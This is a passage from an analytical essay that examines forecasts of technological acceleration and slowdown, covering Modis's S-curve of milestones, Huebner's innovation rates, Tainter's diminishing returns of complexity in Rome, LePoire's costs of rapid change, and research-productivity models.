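This would explain why both curves end in the late 2020s, although Korotayev considers the near-perfect agreement of the dates largely a coincidence. But the explanation covers only human history, and Panov's first six revolutions, which happened before there was any population of human ancestors, lie on the same curve as the later ones. Either some other process happened to produce the same pattern in plants and animals, or the pattern has a cause unrelated to the number of people, such as how the people who compile these lists space the milestones they choose.

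Korotayev also believes that the slowdown began in the early 1970s, but the milestones don't show this. Each list has only one interval between milestones that spans those years, and both intervals are close to what the formula predicts. On Modis's list, the interval after 1950 was 45 years, where the formula gives 38. On Panov's, it was 41 years, exactly matching the formula. Korotayev's evidence for a break comes from population, studies of innovation, and world output, which stopped following its own accelerating curve at about the same time.

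Forecasts of new milestones are hard to check against recent events, partly because a milestone may take decades to look like one. Starting from the internet in about 1995, Korotayev's formula gives new milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis checked a similar forecast in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, some twenty years after the original. An exponential trend in his milestones would have brought new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. Someone else might nominate gene editing for 2012 and mRNA vaccines for 2020, and there is no rule for deciding who is right.

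The fit also can't show what would replace the hyperbola, and Fomin's link between milestones and population shows how widely the possibilities differ. On a hyperbola, the size of the population and its percentage growth rate rise in step, so the milestone rate could depend on either. Since 1970, population has multiplied by about 2.2, while its percentage growth rate has fallen by about half. If milestones depend on the size of the population, they should now arrive roughly twice as often as in 1970. If each one requires population to multiply by 2.8, they should arrive half as often, and stop when population stops growing. Both versions match the record up to 1970 equally well, as does the S-curve that Modis prefers. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis 2026) fits that curve to the timing of milestones from fire to artificial intelligence.

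## The claim that change follows an S-curve and is near its peak

An S-curve, unlike a hyperbola, shows what happens after acceleration ends. The second half of a logistic curve mirrors the first, so anyone who can locate the midpoint can forecast the slowdown. Modis has argued since 2002 that milestones follow such a curve and that we live near its midpoint, when change is fastest. The physicist Jonathan Huebner put the peak of innovation in 1873. Both results depend on the level at which the curve flattens out, which nobody has observed.

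### Why complexity might rise and then fall

Modis takes his theory from physics. Entropy measures disorder, or more exactly the number of arrangements of a system's parts that look the same from outside. In a closed system it never decreases. Modis argues that it grows along an S-curve towards a maximum. By complexity he means how hard a system is to describe, and he treats it as the rate at which entropy grows:

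C ≈ dS/dt

Here *C* is complexity and *S* is entropy. The slope of an S-curve is bell-shaped, so complexity rises, peaks at the midpoint and falls.

Modis takes his main illustration from the physicist Sean Carroll. When cream floats on black coffee, entropy is low and the cup is easy to describe as one layer on top of another. Once the two are fully mixed, entropy is at its maximum and the cup is again easy to describe, because it is all the same light brown. In between, while streaks of cream run through the coffee, a full description would be very long. Carroll and two colleagues simulated this in a 2014 draft, which Modis says is still unpublished. Modis calculated a simpler case, a die that wears down over centuries of throws. Its worn corners first give it a seventh way to land, but it eventually becomes a ball that always lands the same way.

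Modis concedes that his formula depends on how he defines the two terms and "cannot be rigorously generalized in all cases". For instance, entropy stops changing once a system reaches equilibrium, so the formula gives such a system no complexity. Modis accepts that this would be wrong in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A more serious problem with the coffee analogy is that the cup is a closed system. Nobody adds more cream, so its maximum entropy is fixed from the start. Society, however, takes in sunlight and fuel, gives off heat, and keeps finding new materials to work with. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first published in 2022), Modis himself says that his milestones describe an open system. The coffee example shows that complexity can rise and fall, but it gives no reason to think that society is halfway through.

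Modis has also changed what he means by "complexity". In 2002 he wrote that the total complexity of the world was growing along an S-curve, and his bell curve showed how much each milestone added. He concluded that complexity would keep growing, but more slowly. He now uses "complexity" for the amount added and compares the accumulated total to entropy, so the same bell curve has become a forecast that complexity will fall. In both versions every future milestone still adds something, so he is forecasting slower progress, not a simpler society.

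### Fourteen milestones and a bell curve

The evidence is a new list of milestones that covers only human history, whereas the older list began with the Big Bang. Modis collected 128 events from Sagan's calendar, Boyer, a list he had compiled with a colleague, and ChatGPT, whose 25 suggestions he checked and edited. He wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates. Four scientists, two of them laureates, proposed additions. The result was 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to artificial intelligence, which he dates to 2023.

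He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the number of years until the next one. Since every event on the list is among the most important ever, he treats them all as equally important. The complexity that a milestone adds is then

ΔC = I/ΔT

where *I* is the same constant for every milestone and ΔT is the wait until the next. If *I* is 1, this is simply the milestone rate. For example, the internet, dated to 1995, came 28 years before AI, so it added 1/28, or about 0.036.

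To these values Modis fitted the slope of a logistic curve:

ΔC = Mα/[(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

Here *x* is a milestone's number in the sequence, not its date. The fitted midpoint x₀ is 13.71, the steepness α is 0.8119, and the ceiling *M*, the total that all milestones will ever add, is 0.1849. R² is 0.980. The fit uses only the first 13 milestones because nobody can calculate AI's value until the next milestone arrives.

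When *x* is 14, the formula's forecast for AI has a numerator of 0.150 and a denominator of 4.06, so ΔC is 0.037. The wait is 1/ΔC, or 27 years, which puts the next milestone in 2050. Modis suggests that it will be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The wait grows to 35 years when *x* is 15 and 57 years when *x* is 16, which puts the following milestones in 2085 and 2142. Modis published the same three dates in 2025.

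| Milestone | Years to the next, from Modis's dates | Years to the next, from his curve |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 400,000 | 202,000 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 287 | 318 |
| Industrial revolution | 103 | 149 |
| Modern physics | 46 | 74 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 46 | 42 |
| Internet | 28 | 29 |
| Artificial intelligence | not yet known | 27 |
| Next milestone (2050) | not yet known | 35 |

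The observed waits between milestones never get longer, and the latest is the shortest, so the entire falling side of the bell curve is extrapolation. Even if the curve is right, the next wait should be about as long as the last, and the first clearly longer one won't end until 2085. The forecast could fail much sooner if waits began shrinking again as they do on the early part of the curve, where each is about 2.25 times shorter than the one before. The next milestone would then arrive around 2035.

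Modis acknowledges that the values rise exponentially until the Renaissance, so the evidence for a bend comes from the five waits since then. They shrank rapidly from 287 years to 103 to 46, then stayed at 46 before dropping to 28. Five waits are very little data for locating a peak, especially with a formula that has three adjustable constants.

The last wait also depends on how Modis dates AI. His 14th milestone includes big data and social media, which were widespread long before 2023, though in 2012 he dismissed a suggestion that Facebook belonged on his list. Dating the milestone to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, would give a wait of 17 years after the internet, and the last step would then look like the steep ones before it.

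The assumption of equal importance matters just as much, because it makes a milestone's complexity depend on when the next one arrives. When AI came earlier than Modis had forecast, his estimate for the internet rose by about a third, although nothing about the internet had changed. He expects the next interval to lengthen from 27 years to 35, an increase of 30%. If the milestone of 2050 turned out to be 30% more important than AI, it would add as much complexity as AI did and there would be no decline, but nobody can measure importance that finely. Modis warned in 2002 that the confidence levels he gave for his fits did not cover this source of error.

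### What happened to the forecasts of 2002

Modis deserves credit for making forecasts that could fail. In 2002 he fitted two curves to his older list and gave the S-curve a confidence level of 70%, against 30% for an exponential. The exponential implied successive waits of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years, and so on, for the next milestones, while the S-curve implied 38, 45 and 69. He first gave the S-curve's dates as 2038, 2083 and 2152, counting from 2000. But the last milestone on the list was the internet in 1995, and in 2022 he restated the first two dates as 2033 and 2078. By 2022, five of the milestones predicted by the exponential had failed to appear, which he took as confirmation that change was near its peak.

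He then accepted AI as a milestone, ten years earlier than he had forecast. The 28-year wait was still closer to the S-curve forecast of 38 years than to the exponential forecast of 13.

But the exponential was a very weak alternative. It was exponential in the number of the milestone, not in calendar time, so each wait between milestones was about 2.1 times shorter than the one before. Waits that shrink by a constant factor produce a hyperbola, here with a singularity in the 2020s, so this curve was certain to fail. Modis did not test anything in between, such as a constant rate or one that rises exponentially in calendar time. Repeating the previous wait of 45 years would have put the next milestone in 2040, an error only seven years larger than that of his forecast.

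The supposed peak has also moved. In 2002 the midpoint was 27.89, which Modis converted to about 1990, on a list where the internet was number 28. On the new list the internet is number 13 and the midpoint is 13.71, which the same conversion puts at about 2015. So the peak moved 25 years later in the 23 years after the first paper. The ceiling rose by about a third, from 0.1375 to 0.1849. Modis had also revised his dates and dropped everything before humans, but by his own account the earlier milestones barely affect the curve, so most of the shift must come from the recent ones, above all AI.

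The estimated date of the peak varies with the list of events used. Modis tried his method on 13 "critical transitions" chosen by Richard Coren and got a midpoint around 1860. He considered this exceptionally close to 1990, though partly by luck. The 130-year difference is tiny in a history of 15 billion years, but it is far too large to establish whether acceleration is ending now.

### Inventions per person

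Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used a much longer list of about 7,200 events since the end of the Dark Ages, taken from a published history of science and technology. He counted the events in each year and divided by world population. He reasoned that inventions per person would keep rising if technology had no limit, because each generation has more to build on, but would rise and then fall if it had one.

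His fitted curve peaks in 1873 and falls by more than 60% by 2000, despite far more schooling and the invention of the computer. His second measure, patents granted to Americans divided by the US population, peaked in 1916.

Huebner concluded that technology is approaching an economic limit, beyond which inventions are possible but not worth their cost. He compared such inventions to a canal across the United States, which engineers could dig but nobody would pay for. To estimate how close the limit is, he multiplied his curve by population to get total events per year, then added these up over all time, including the future. He estimated that humanity had reached 85% of the total by 2004 and projected 90% for 2018 and 95% for 2038. He considered another explanation, that people are reaching the limits of the human brain. In that case, he thought, AI or better ways of filtering information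 might raise the rate again.

The choice to divide by world population largely determines the date of the peak. The table gives both versions, calculated from Huebner's equation.

| | 1873 | 1900 | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population (billions) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Events a year per billion people | 15.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Events a year in total | 21 | 26 | 41 | 36 |

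Without dividing by population, innovation rose by about 40% over the 20th century, and the peak moves from 1873 to about 1980. Huebner acknowledged that the 20th century had more innovations than the 19th. He called his choice of divisor cautious, because dividing by income per person, which grew more than ninefold in that century, would make the decline steeper. The result therefore depends heavily on the divisor. For technology as a whole, the total matters more than the rate per person, because an invention is useful to everyone who can copy it, however many people there are.

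Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, replied that innovators are a shrinking share of the world's population. If most people added since 1900 had little schooling and no access to a laboratory, the number of innovations per person would fall even if every inventor stayed as productive as before. Huebner knew of this problem and included the US patents partly to address it.

The patent data were poor evidence of a permanent decline. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reported that patents per American had halved by 1985 but were back to 75% of their peak in 1999. John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, pointed out that newer figures put them at 95%. The US population had nearly tripled since the peak, so the country was granting more than two and a half times as many patents as it had then. A patent can cover a trivial idea, however, so this recovery doesn't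 prove that important inventions recovered too.

Smart also objected that lists of events miss progress inside familiar products. A Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but the technologies under their hoods are very different. Huebner's list also overcounts some progress, and nobody has a rule for weighing one error against the other. Smart noted that the list contains 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, most of which he thought some people would call marginal improvements.

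The 85% figure is less well supported than the fall in inventions per person. Huebner's curve is a modified bell with a finite area under it, so fitting it to any data would give a limit. The data determine only where that limit falls, which depends on the part of the curve that lies in the future. If inventions per person levelled off instead of falling towards zero, the total would have no limit.

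### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

LePoire's *Expansion and Integration Phases in Big History* describes life, humans and civilisation as the first half of one S-shaped pattern of growth. His *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection* examines energy, the social response to environmental problems, and fundamental discoveries for evidence of a turning point. If society is now at the midpoint, as many discoveries remain as people have already made, whereas Huebner's curve leaves 15% of technology still to come.

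The second half of a symmetrical S-curve takes as long as the first. The first 14 milestones on Modis's list took about 700,000 years, so the next 14 would also take hundreds of thousands of years.

LePoire also notes, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth*, that the data Modis published in 2002 could be the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity. The mathematics shows why the two are so hard to tell apart. Well before the midpoint, the formula for an S-curve is almost the same as

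M e^(α(x − x₀))

which is an exponential. Doubling *M* while increasing x₀ by 0.69/α leaves this expression unchanged. With Modis's α the increase is 0.85, less than one milestone. So the early data fit a ceiling twice as high just as well, provided that the peak comes one milestone later. Only the bend can distinguish them, and on his list the bend depends on the last few waits.

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) gives an extreme example, with two curves for world population whose ceilings differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The curve based on population since the time of Christ has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, with an error of up to 75% either way. The S-curve fitted to population since 1950 gives about 9 billion in 2040 and is close to levelling off.

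S-curves can forecast well when the bend is already clear. Modis fitted one to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the actual share levelled off near there by the mid-1990s. His forecast for the internet did much worse. He expected the share of users outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. Well over half the world's people are now online, and only about a tenth of them live in those two regions, so the rest of the world must have passed 33% by a wide margin. Modis did expect a new S-curve to begin after a pause of about a decade, once poorer countries had built networks, but that makes his ceiling only a temporary limit.

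Kurzweil claims that new methods replace exhausted ones across technology as a whole. Modis answered that a series of small S-curves forms a large one, which must also flatten. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries and Italy built its railways in three waves, and both totals followed an S-curve. Modis is probably right that no series can continue upwards forever. But someone still has to estimate the large curve's ceiling from its early part, which is the same problem as with a small curve, on a longer timescale. In 2002 he divided the whole record into seven successive S-curves, the last running from the Renaissance to modern physics, and predicted that the eighth would lead downwards, but the first seven all led upwards and provide no evidence for that.

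The ceiling would be more credible if it had a known cause and not just a fitted curve. Modis mentions that population growth peaked 23 to 25 years before his complexity curve, but he does not claim this as proof. He also cites the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who argued that a network with too many connections adapts as badly as one with too few. If that applies to societies, complexity itself limits further change.

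## How the costs of complexity could slow a society down

Technological change may slow because complexity is costly. Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, argued that states such as the Western Roman Empire collapsed because each addition to their complexity eventually cost more than it returned. A milder form of the same mechanism would slow progress long before it caused a collapse. LePoire adds a cost that depends on how fast a society changes rather than on how complex it already is.

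### Why each solution returns less than the last

Tainter treats societies as organisations for solving problems. When food runs short or an enemy appears, people add canals, specialists, officials, laws and soldiers. To show how widely societies differ in the number of such parts, he compares the 3,000 to 6,000 cultural elements counted among the native peoples of western North America with the more than 500,000 types of artefact that US forces landed at Casablanca in the Second World War.

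Every part of a complex society needs upkeep. An official draws a salary in quiet years as well as in a crisis, so the cost per person rises as the society becomes more complex. Returns fall because people sensibly choose the cheapest solutions first. They farm the best land and dig the shallowest coal before turning to worse land and deeper coal. American dairy farms followed this pattern between 1850 and 1910. Farmers fed their cows better, kept milking through the winter and met stricter hygiene rules. Milk per cow rose by half, but the work per cow rose by more than 80%, so an hour of labour produced 17.5% less milk.

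The table uses invented figures to show how this can end. Each addition to complexity costs 5 units a year to maintain.

| Additions so far | Total benefit | Gain from the latest addition | Total upkeep | Benefit minus upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 32 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| 3 | 38 | 6 | 15 | 23 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 38 | −2 | 25 | 13 |

Returns start falling with the second addition, but people keep getting better off until the third. The fourth still solves a problem, but it costs 5 and adds only 2 in benefits. After the fifth, people have the same benefits as after the third, but their costs are 10 higher. They would gain by going back, which is why Tainter calls collapse an "economizing process".

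In his view, a society can't stop at the third addition, because new problems keep arriving and it must respond to them just to keep what it has. Its reserves shrink until it can no longer survive a shock it would once have absorbed. Provinces and taxpayers may also decide they would do better alone.

A new technology or source of energy can raise returns again. Tainter describes how the English, running short of wood, turned to coal, which was dirtier and more expensive to obtain. The mines flooded as they got deeper, and people developed steam engines to pump them out. He tells this as a story of rising costs, but one result was the steam engine. Returns in dairy farming recovered too. An American cow now gives about 24,000 pounds of milk a year, up from 3,570 in 1910, and needs far less labour.

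So returns tend to fall within one technology, but not necessarily from one technology to the next. Tainter accepts this and expects returns to fall again after each recovery. His mechanism therefore leads to a lasting slowdown only if the recoveries become rarer or smaller, and he has no way to calculate when that will happen.

### What Rome paid for its empire

Conquest paid for itself at first. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget to 200 million sesterces, and the conquest of Syria in 63 BC helped raise it to 340 million. But Rome could plunder a province only once, and then had to pay for its garrisons and officials for centuries. Expansion largely ended under Augustus, and later emperors had to fund the army mainly from the yearly harvest.

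Roman emperors covered many shortfalls by putting less silver in the coins. The silver content of the denarius averaged 92% under Nero, 80% under Antoninus Pius a century later, and 58% under Septimius Severus around the year 200. By the 260s, the coin that had largely replaced the denarius was less than 5% silver. A soldier's pay rose from 225 denarii a year under Augustus to 750 by 235. The army roughly doubled over the next century and a half, to about 650,000 men, but all this spending added almost no territory.

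Farmers owed tax on their land whether or not they cultivated it, and many left. In 422, more than a third of the imperial land in one North African province was deserted, and more than half in the neighboring province. Some peasants welcomed the invaders. The last western emperor lost his throne in 476.

These figures show rising costs, but there is no measure of what the empire's subjects got in return. Tainter concedes that a quantitative test is impossible, because no ancient society that collapsed kept the necessary records. Disease may also explain part of the decline instead. A plague that began in about 165 killed up to a third of the people in some areas, and most of the fall in the silver content came after it. Tainter replies that Rome survived worse when it was younger. It recovered from its disasters against Hannibal, but smaller losses at the battle of Hadrianople in 378 weakened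 it severely.

Historians have raised other objections. Peter Heather points to archaeological surveys that found a prosperous countryside in most provinces during the 4th century, when taxes were supposedly ruining it. He attributes the collapse more to stronger neighbours and the arrival of the Huns. Bryan Ward-Perkins uses pottery, roof tiles and the size of cattle to argue that living standards fell steeply after the collapse. This is hard to reconcile with Tainter's view that much of the population may have gained, although Tainter can cite North Africa, where prosperity rose under the Vandals.

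The eastern half of the Roman Empire had similar institutions but outlived the western half by nearly a thousand years. Tainter attributes this to the West having a third of the East's budget and a northern frontier more than twice as long. His explanation is reasonable, but it makes wealth and geography at least as important as complexity. He also claims that once returns are falling, collapse "becomes a mathematical likelihood", and that if Germanic tribes had not toppled Rome, then Arabs, Mongols or Turks would have. This forecast can't be proved wrong because it has no time limit.

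Rome is a good example of a society whose upkeep costs continued after the windfall that had paid for them was gone. It is weaker evidence that complexity itself brought the empire down, and it shows little about a society that invents constantly, because the Romans did not invest in research.

### When change comes faster than people can absorb it

LePoire is concerned with the problems caused by rapid change. Skills and equipment become obsolete before they have paid for themselves. There is little time for testing, so people discover problems such as ransomware only after a technology is in wide use. Companies that had cut their inventories to a minimum before COVID-19 had never tested that system against a long disruption, and their supply chains fell into chaos. Businesses also have to plan without knowing which technology will win. Chip makers reduced this uncertainty by using Moore's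 law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a shared timetable.

Institutions adapt even more slowly. According to LePoire, markets respond quickly to new demands, but democratic governments have to deliberate before they can deal with the harm. If laws, schools and professions can adapt only so fast, they limit how quickly technology changes people's lives, even if inventors never slow down.

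His clearest example of slow adoption is the personal computer, which took about ten years to raise workers' productivity. But a constant delay doesn't slow the pace of change, because if every invention took ten years to spread, adoption would follow the same curve as invention, ten years later. Adoption limits the pace only if the delay keeps growing or if people can absorb only a certain amount of change each year.

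Switching costs limit how often people change their tools, but they would limit long-run progress only if bigger improvements took proportionately longer to learn. Suppose that a new tool raises a firm's output by 10%, but the firm loses half a year's output learning to use it. The firm recovers the loss in five years. If a version that is 10% better comes out every three years, the firm loses by adopting each in turn. But it can skip two versions and adopt the third, which raises output by 33%. If the firm loses no more output to learning than before, it recovers the loss in a year and a half. It is plausible that bigger changes to legal systems and professions do take proportionately longer to learn, but LePoire does not measure this.

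LePoire cites one sign that the costs of progress may already cancel out its benefits. He says the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI), an alternative to gross domestic product (GDP), seems to have peaked in the mid-1970s while GDP kept rising. GDP counts the clean-up after an accident as a gain and leaves out unpaid work such as raising children. The GPI result depends on how its compilers price such things, and LePoire admits that new measures are difficult to agree on.

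The title of LePoire's paper, *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, comes from a dangerous experiment in early nuclear physics. As he tells it, experimenters moved two halves of a critical mass of plutonium closer together, which gave them more reactions to study but less margin for error. Twice something slipped, and the experimenters received lethal radiation. He compares the gap between the halves with the time left before the singularity date. Getting closer brings more technology, but at some point society can't adopt it fast enough and the result is chaos.

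The comparison with plutonium is partly misleading. Plutonium becomes dangerous because the reaction runs away, whereas a society that couldn't absorb new technology would adopt it more slowly or break down. Physicists could also measure how close plutonium was to the critical point, but nobody can measure this for a society.

### Looking for clues in other systems

Nobody can rerun history at a different speed, so LePoire looks for clues in natural systems, in physics and software, in imagined histories with less or more energy, and in emerging technologies. A forest that regrows after a fire, for example, becomes more complex until something such as water runs short, and then becomes less complex without descending into chaos. In fundamental physics, discoveries came fastest in the early and middle 20th century. These cases show that a complex system can slow down without collapsing, but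 not how often this happens, because LePoire chose them as illustrations and did not count the systems that collapsed.

LePoire's imaginary histories concern energy. He considers a large flow of it necessary but not sufficient for complexity. In a world without fossil fuels, he suggests, little would have changed until the late 19th century, because most early steam engines burned wood and physicists would still have worked out electricity. After that, wood would have become scarce. Dams would have supplied most of the electricity, farmers would have had less fertiliser, and computers would have come much later. He concludes that change would probably have slowed before technology reached today's level.

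Such a story can show connections, but not when a slowdown would happen. Tainter's history of coal points to a much earlier break. Engineers developed the steam engine to drain coal mines, so without coal, the Industrial Revolution might have stalled before the 19th century.

The opposite scenario, in which cheap nuclear power spreads after the Second World War, helps separate two possible causes of a slowdown. If energy limits technological change, acceleration should have continued longer. If institutions limit it, the slowdown should have come anyway, though with less pollution and cheaper power. LePoire leaves the question open. France, his example of a country that accepted nuclear power, is a poor test. Its growth slowed after the early 1970s, as its neighbours' did, but one country can't set the world's pace of technological change.

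Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, argued that people usually add complexity to solve a problem and then have to find the energy to run it. He rejected the common view that surplus energy comes first and lets societies become complex. If he is right, a society can't avoid an energy shortage just by choosing to consume less, because the problems that made it complex would remain.

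### Hiding complexity in standard parts

A technology can grow more complex without making life harder for the people who use it. If each of 100 parts in a machine can affect every other, a designer must consider 4,950 connections. If engineers group the parts into ten sealed units of ten, which affect one another only as units, the total falls to 495, with 45 connections inside each unit and 45 between units. Someone who works on one unit needs to know only the 45 connections inside it and its nine connections to other units.

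Early programmers wrote step-by-step instructions on punched cards. Later programmers built layers of software, so that someone who writes an app needn't think about the electronics underneath. According to LePoire, this first made software more complicated, because programmers had to understand how its many components were related. Free shared libraries then made the work simpler, as did online environments that keep the components compatible. He expects something similar with electric cars. They have fewer parts than petrol cars and need less maintenance, but battery research and the software for automated driving become more complex.

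Teachers also do this with knowledge. Only a few people understood calculus in the 17th century, but it is now a high-school subject. If each generation can learn the essentials faster than the last, knowledge can grow without training taking up a whole career.

Relying on standard parts stops working when too many people depend on a part that few can make. As the most advanced chips became more complex and expensive, fewer companies could make them. Carmakers could use chips as ordinary components without understanding them, but they still depended on the chip makers. During the pandemic, chip makers changed their production lines and were slow to change back, and car assembly lines had to shut down.

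The other common software failure comes with age. Code doesn't wear out, but users want new functions and the operating system keeps changing. Programmers patch the code each time, and eventually the patches cause so many problems that someone has to rewrite the whole program. This is close to Tainter's mechanism, because each patch is an easy solution that makes the next one harder. The rewrite takes a lot of work, but it simplifies the program so that it can keep growing.

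Tainter doubted that whole societies could escape so easily. He argued that builders can replace expensive wood with plastic, but no product can replace government or management. Computers make administration cheaper, but he expected the returns from using them to diminish too.

### Collapse, slower progress or a simpler way to grow

Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of political and social complexity within a few decades. He thinks that no country can now collapse alone, because neighbours would absorb it or lenders would rescue it, so the next collapse would be worldwide. He also thinks that rivalry stops any country from choosing a simpler life, since the others would gain a military advantage. But he wrote that the major powers could bear diminishing returns "well into the future".

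His modern figures fit slower progress better than collapse, because they show returns that are falling but still positive. For example, an extra dollar spent on producing energy yielded less energy in 1976 than in 1960, but it still yielded some. He picked these examples to illustrate his argument and did not survey a whole economy, so they don't prove that returns are falling overall.

Growth can continue after simplification if reorganising reduces the upkeep of complexity. In the table of invented figures, cutting the upkeep of each addition from 5 to 1 would make the fourth addition worthwhile, because it gains 2. The fifth would still do harm. Lower upkeep therefore lets a society add more complexity before it reaches a limit, but only new technology or better solutions can increase the gain from each addition.

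LePoire thinks that a slower pace could be a relief. He compares it to annealing, in which a metalworker heats a metal and lets it cool slowly so that the atoms settle and many defects disappear. Slower change would give people time to test products properly and deal with problems left over from earlier technologies. Skills and equipment would stay useful longer. He also expects less inequality, because the first benefits of a new technology go to those who can afford it early. That is less certain, since slower change might also protect established companies from new competitors.

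Slowing down would relieve only the costs of speed. If those costs are the main limit on progress, the pace of change could settle at whatever people can absorb. The upkeep that Tainter describes would not shrink when change slowed, and a society with less growth would find it harder to sustain. In that case, progress would keep slowing until people found a new source of energy or a way to organise themselves that used fewer resources.

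## Why new ideas take more research effort

Research has diminishing returns like those Tainter described. If people make the easiest discoveries first, later ones take more work, and progress slows unless researchers keep increasing their efforts. In the United States, each percentage point of technological growth now takes many times more research than it did in the 1930s. Economists disagree about whether ideas have become harder to find or something else is slowing growth.

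### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which disputes Kurzweil's forecast for 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarises their argument. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045, mainly because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to learn anything further.

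In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves contrasted the brain with a computer chip, which repeats the same transistor billions of times. Evolution has shaped each of the brain's circuits for its own task, and the closer scientists look, the more variation they find. Kling quoted this passage in *The Complexity Brake* and thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it.

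In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained a week later that Allen had apparently not read his book. He argued that the brain's design must be far simpler than its details. A brain has more than 100 trillion connections, but the genome that guides its growth holds only about 50 million bytes once its repetitions are compressed. The brain must therefore repeat the same patterns, and experience fills in the rest. Kurzweil added that both software and the tools for studying the brain were improving, the tools exponentially. Between 1988 and 2003, better algorithms had made computers 43,000 times faster at one production-planning problem, and better processors had contributed another factor of 1,000.

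Neuroscience since then fits Allen and Greaves's view better. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't fully explain how it produces the worm's behaviour. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The tools improved enormously, but mapping a brain doesn't explain how it works. A small genome doesn't make the brain easy to understand either, because short instructions can produce very complicated results.

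Engineers have built AI without waiting for neuroscience. Allen and Greaves had wrongly claimed, in a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, that nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Language models are built from many copies of a few simple parts. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and nobody needs to know what each number does. These models now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, although their makers only partly understand how they do it.

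Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work almost as well. Kurzweil was therefore right that a simple design can produce complex behaviour, though he expected engineers to learn much of that design from the brain.

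This progress took rapidly growing resources. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. A field can therefore advance quickly even while each step takes more resources than the last. AI Impacts noted that Allen gave no measures of progress that could show whether it was too slow for a singularity by 2045. Economists who study research try to measure both progress and the effort behind it.

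### How much effort steady growth needs

The usual equation for the production of ideas is

growth rate of A = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort, usually counted in researchers, and *a* is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is lower, growth less than doubles because researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is 0, as in Kremer's simple model, past discoveries don't affect percentage growth. When β is 3, the same research effort produces one-eighth as much percentage growth each time technology doubles.

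Growth stays constant only if effort rises fast enough to cancel the growing difficulty, which requires

λ × (growth rate of S) = β × (growth rate of A)

If λ is 1 and β is 3, technology that grows by 2% a year needs research effort that grows by 6% a year. That means about 20 times as many researchers after 50 years and hundreds of times as many after a century.

With constant effort, growth starts at some rate *g* and after *t* years has fallen to

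g/(1 + βgt)

Technology's growth rate would drop from 2% a year to 0.5% after 50 years and 0.3% after 100. Technology would still nearly double over the century and would never reach a ceiling, so rising difficulty alone doesn't produce Modis's S-curve.

A singularity at a finite date requires technology to increase research effort. Suppose that each 1% improvement in technology increases effort by θ%, so that *S* is proportional to A^θ. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to

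A^(λθ − β)

The exponent, λθ − β, is the *feedback strength*. If it is positive, growth is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If it is zero, growth is exponential, and if it is negative, growth slows down. The table shows annual growth in technology when λ is 1 and β is 3.

| Research effort | Growth now | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
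| Constant | 2% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Grows by 3% a year | 2% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Grows by 6% a year | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Grows by 4% for each 1% of technology | 2% | 4% | no value | no value |

In Kremer's loop, a 1% improvement in technology could support about 3% more people. This makes θ equal to 3, so with λ at 1 the loop leads to a singularity for any β below 3. The demographic transition broke the link between better technology and a larger population. Richer countries have more money to spend on research, but researchers' wages rise with everyone else's, so the same share of national income hires the same share of the population. That leaves θ close to zero. Steady growth then depends on a growing population, a growing share of people in research, or machines that can do researchers' work.

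### Chips, crops and medicines

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how *research productivity*, defined as percentage growth divided by the number of researchers, has changed. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay would not look like more research. As the blog Nintil puts it, they took the optimistic view that progress continues as usual and asked what it costs.

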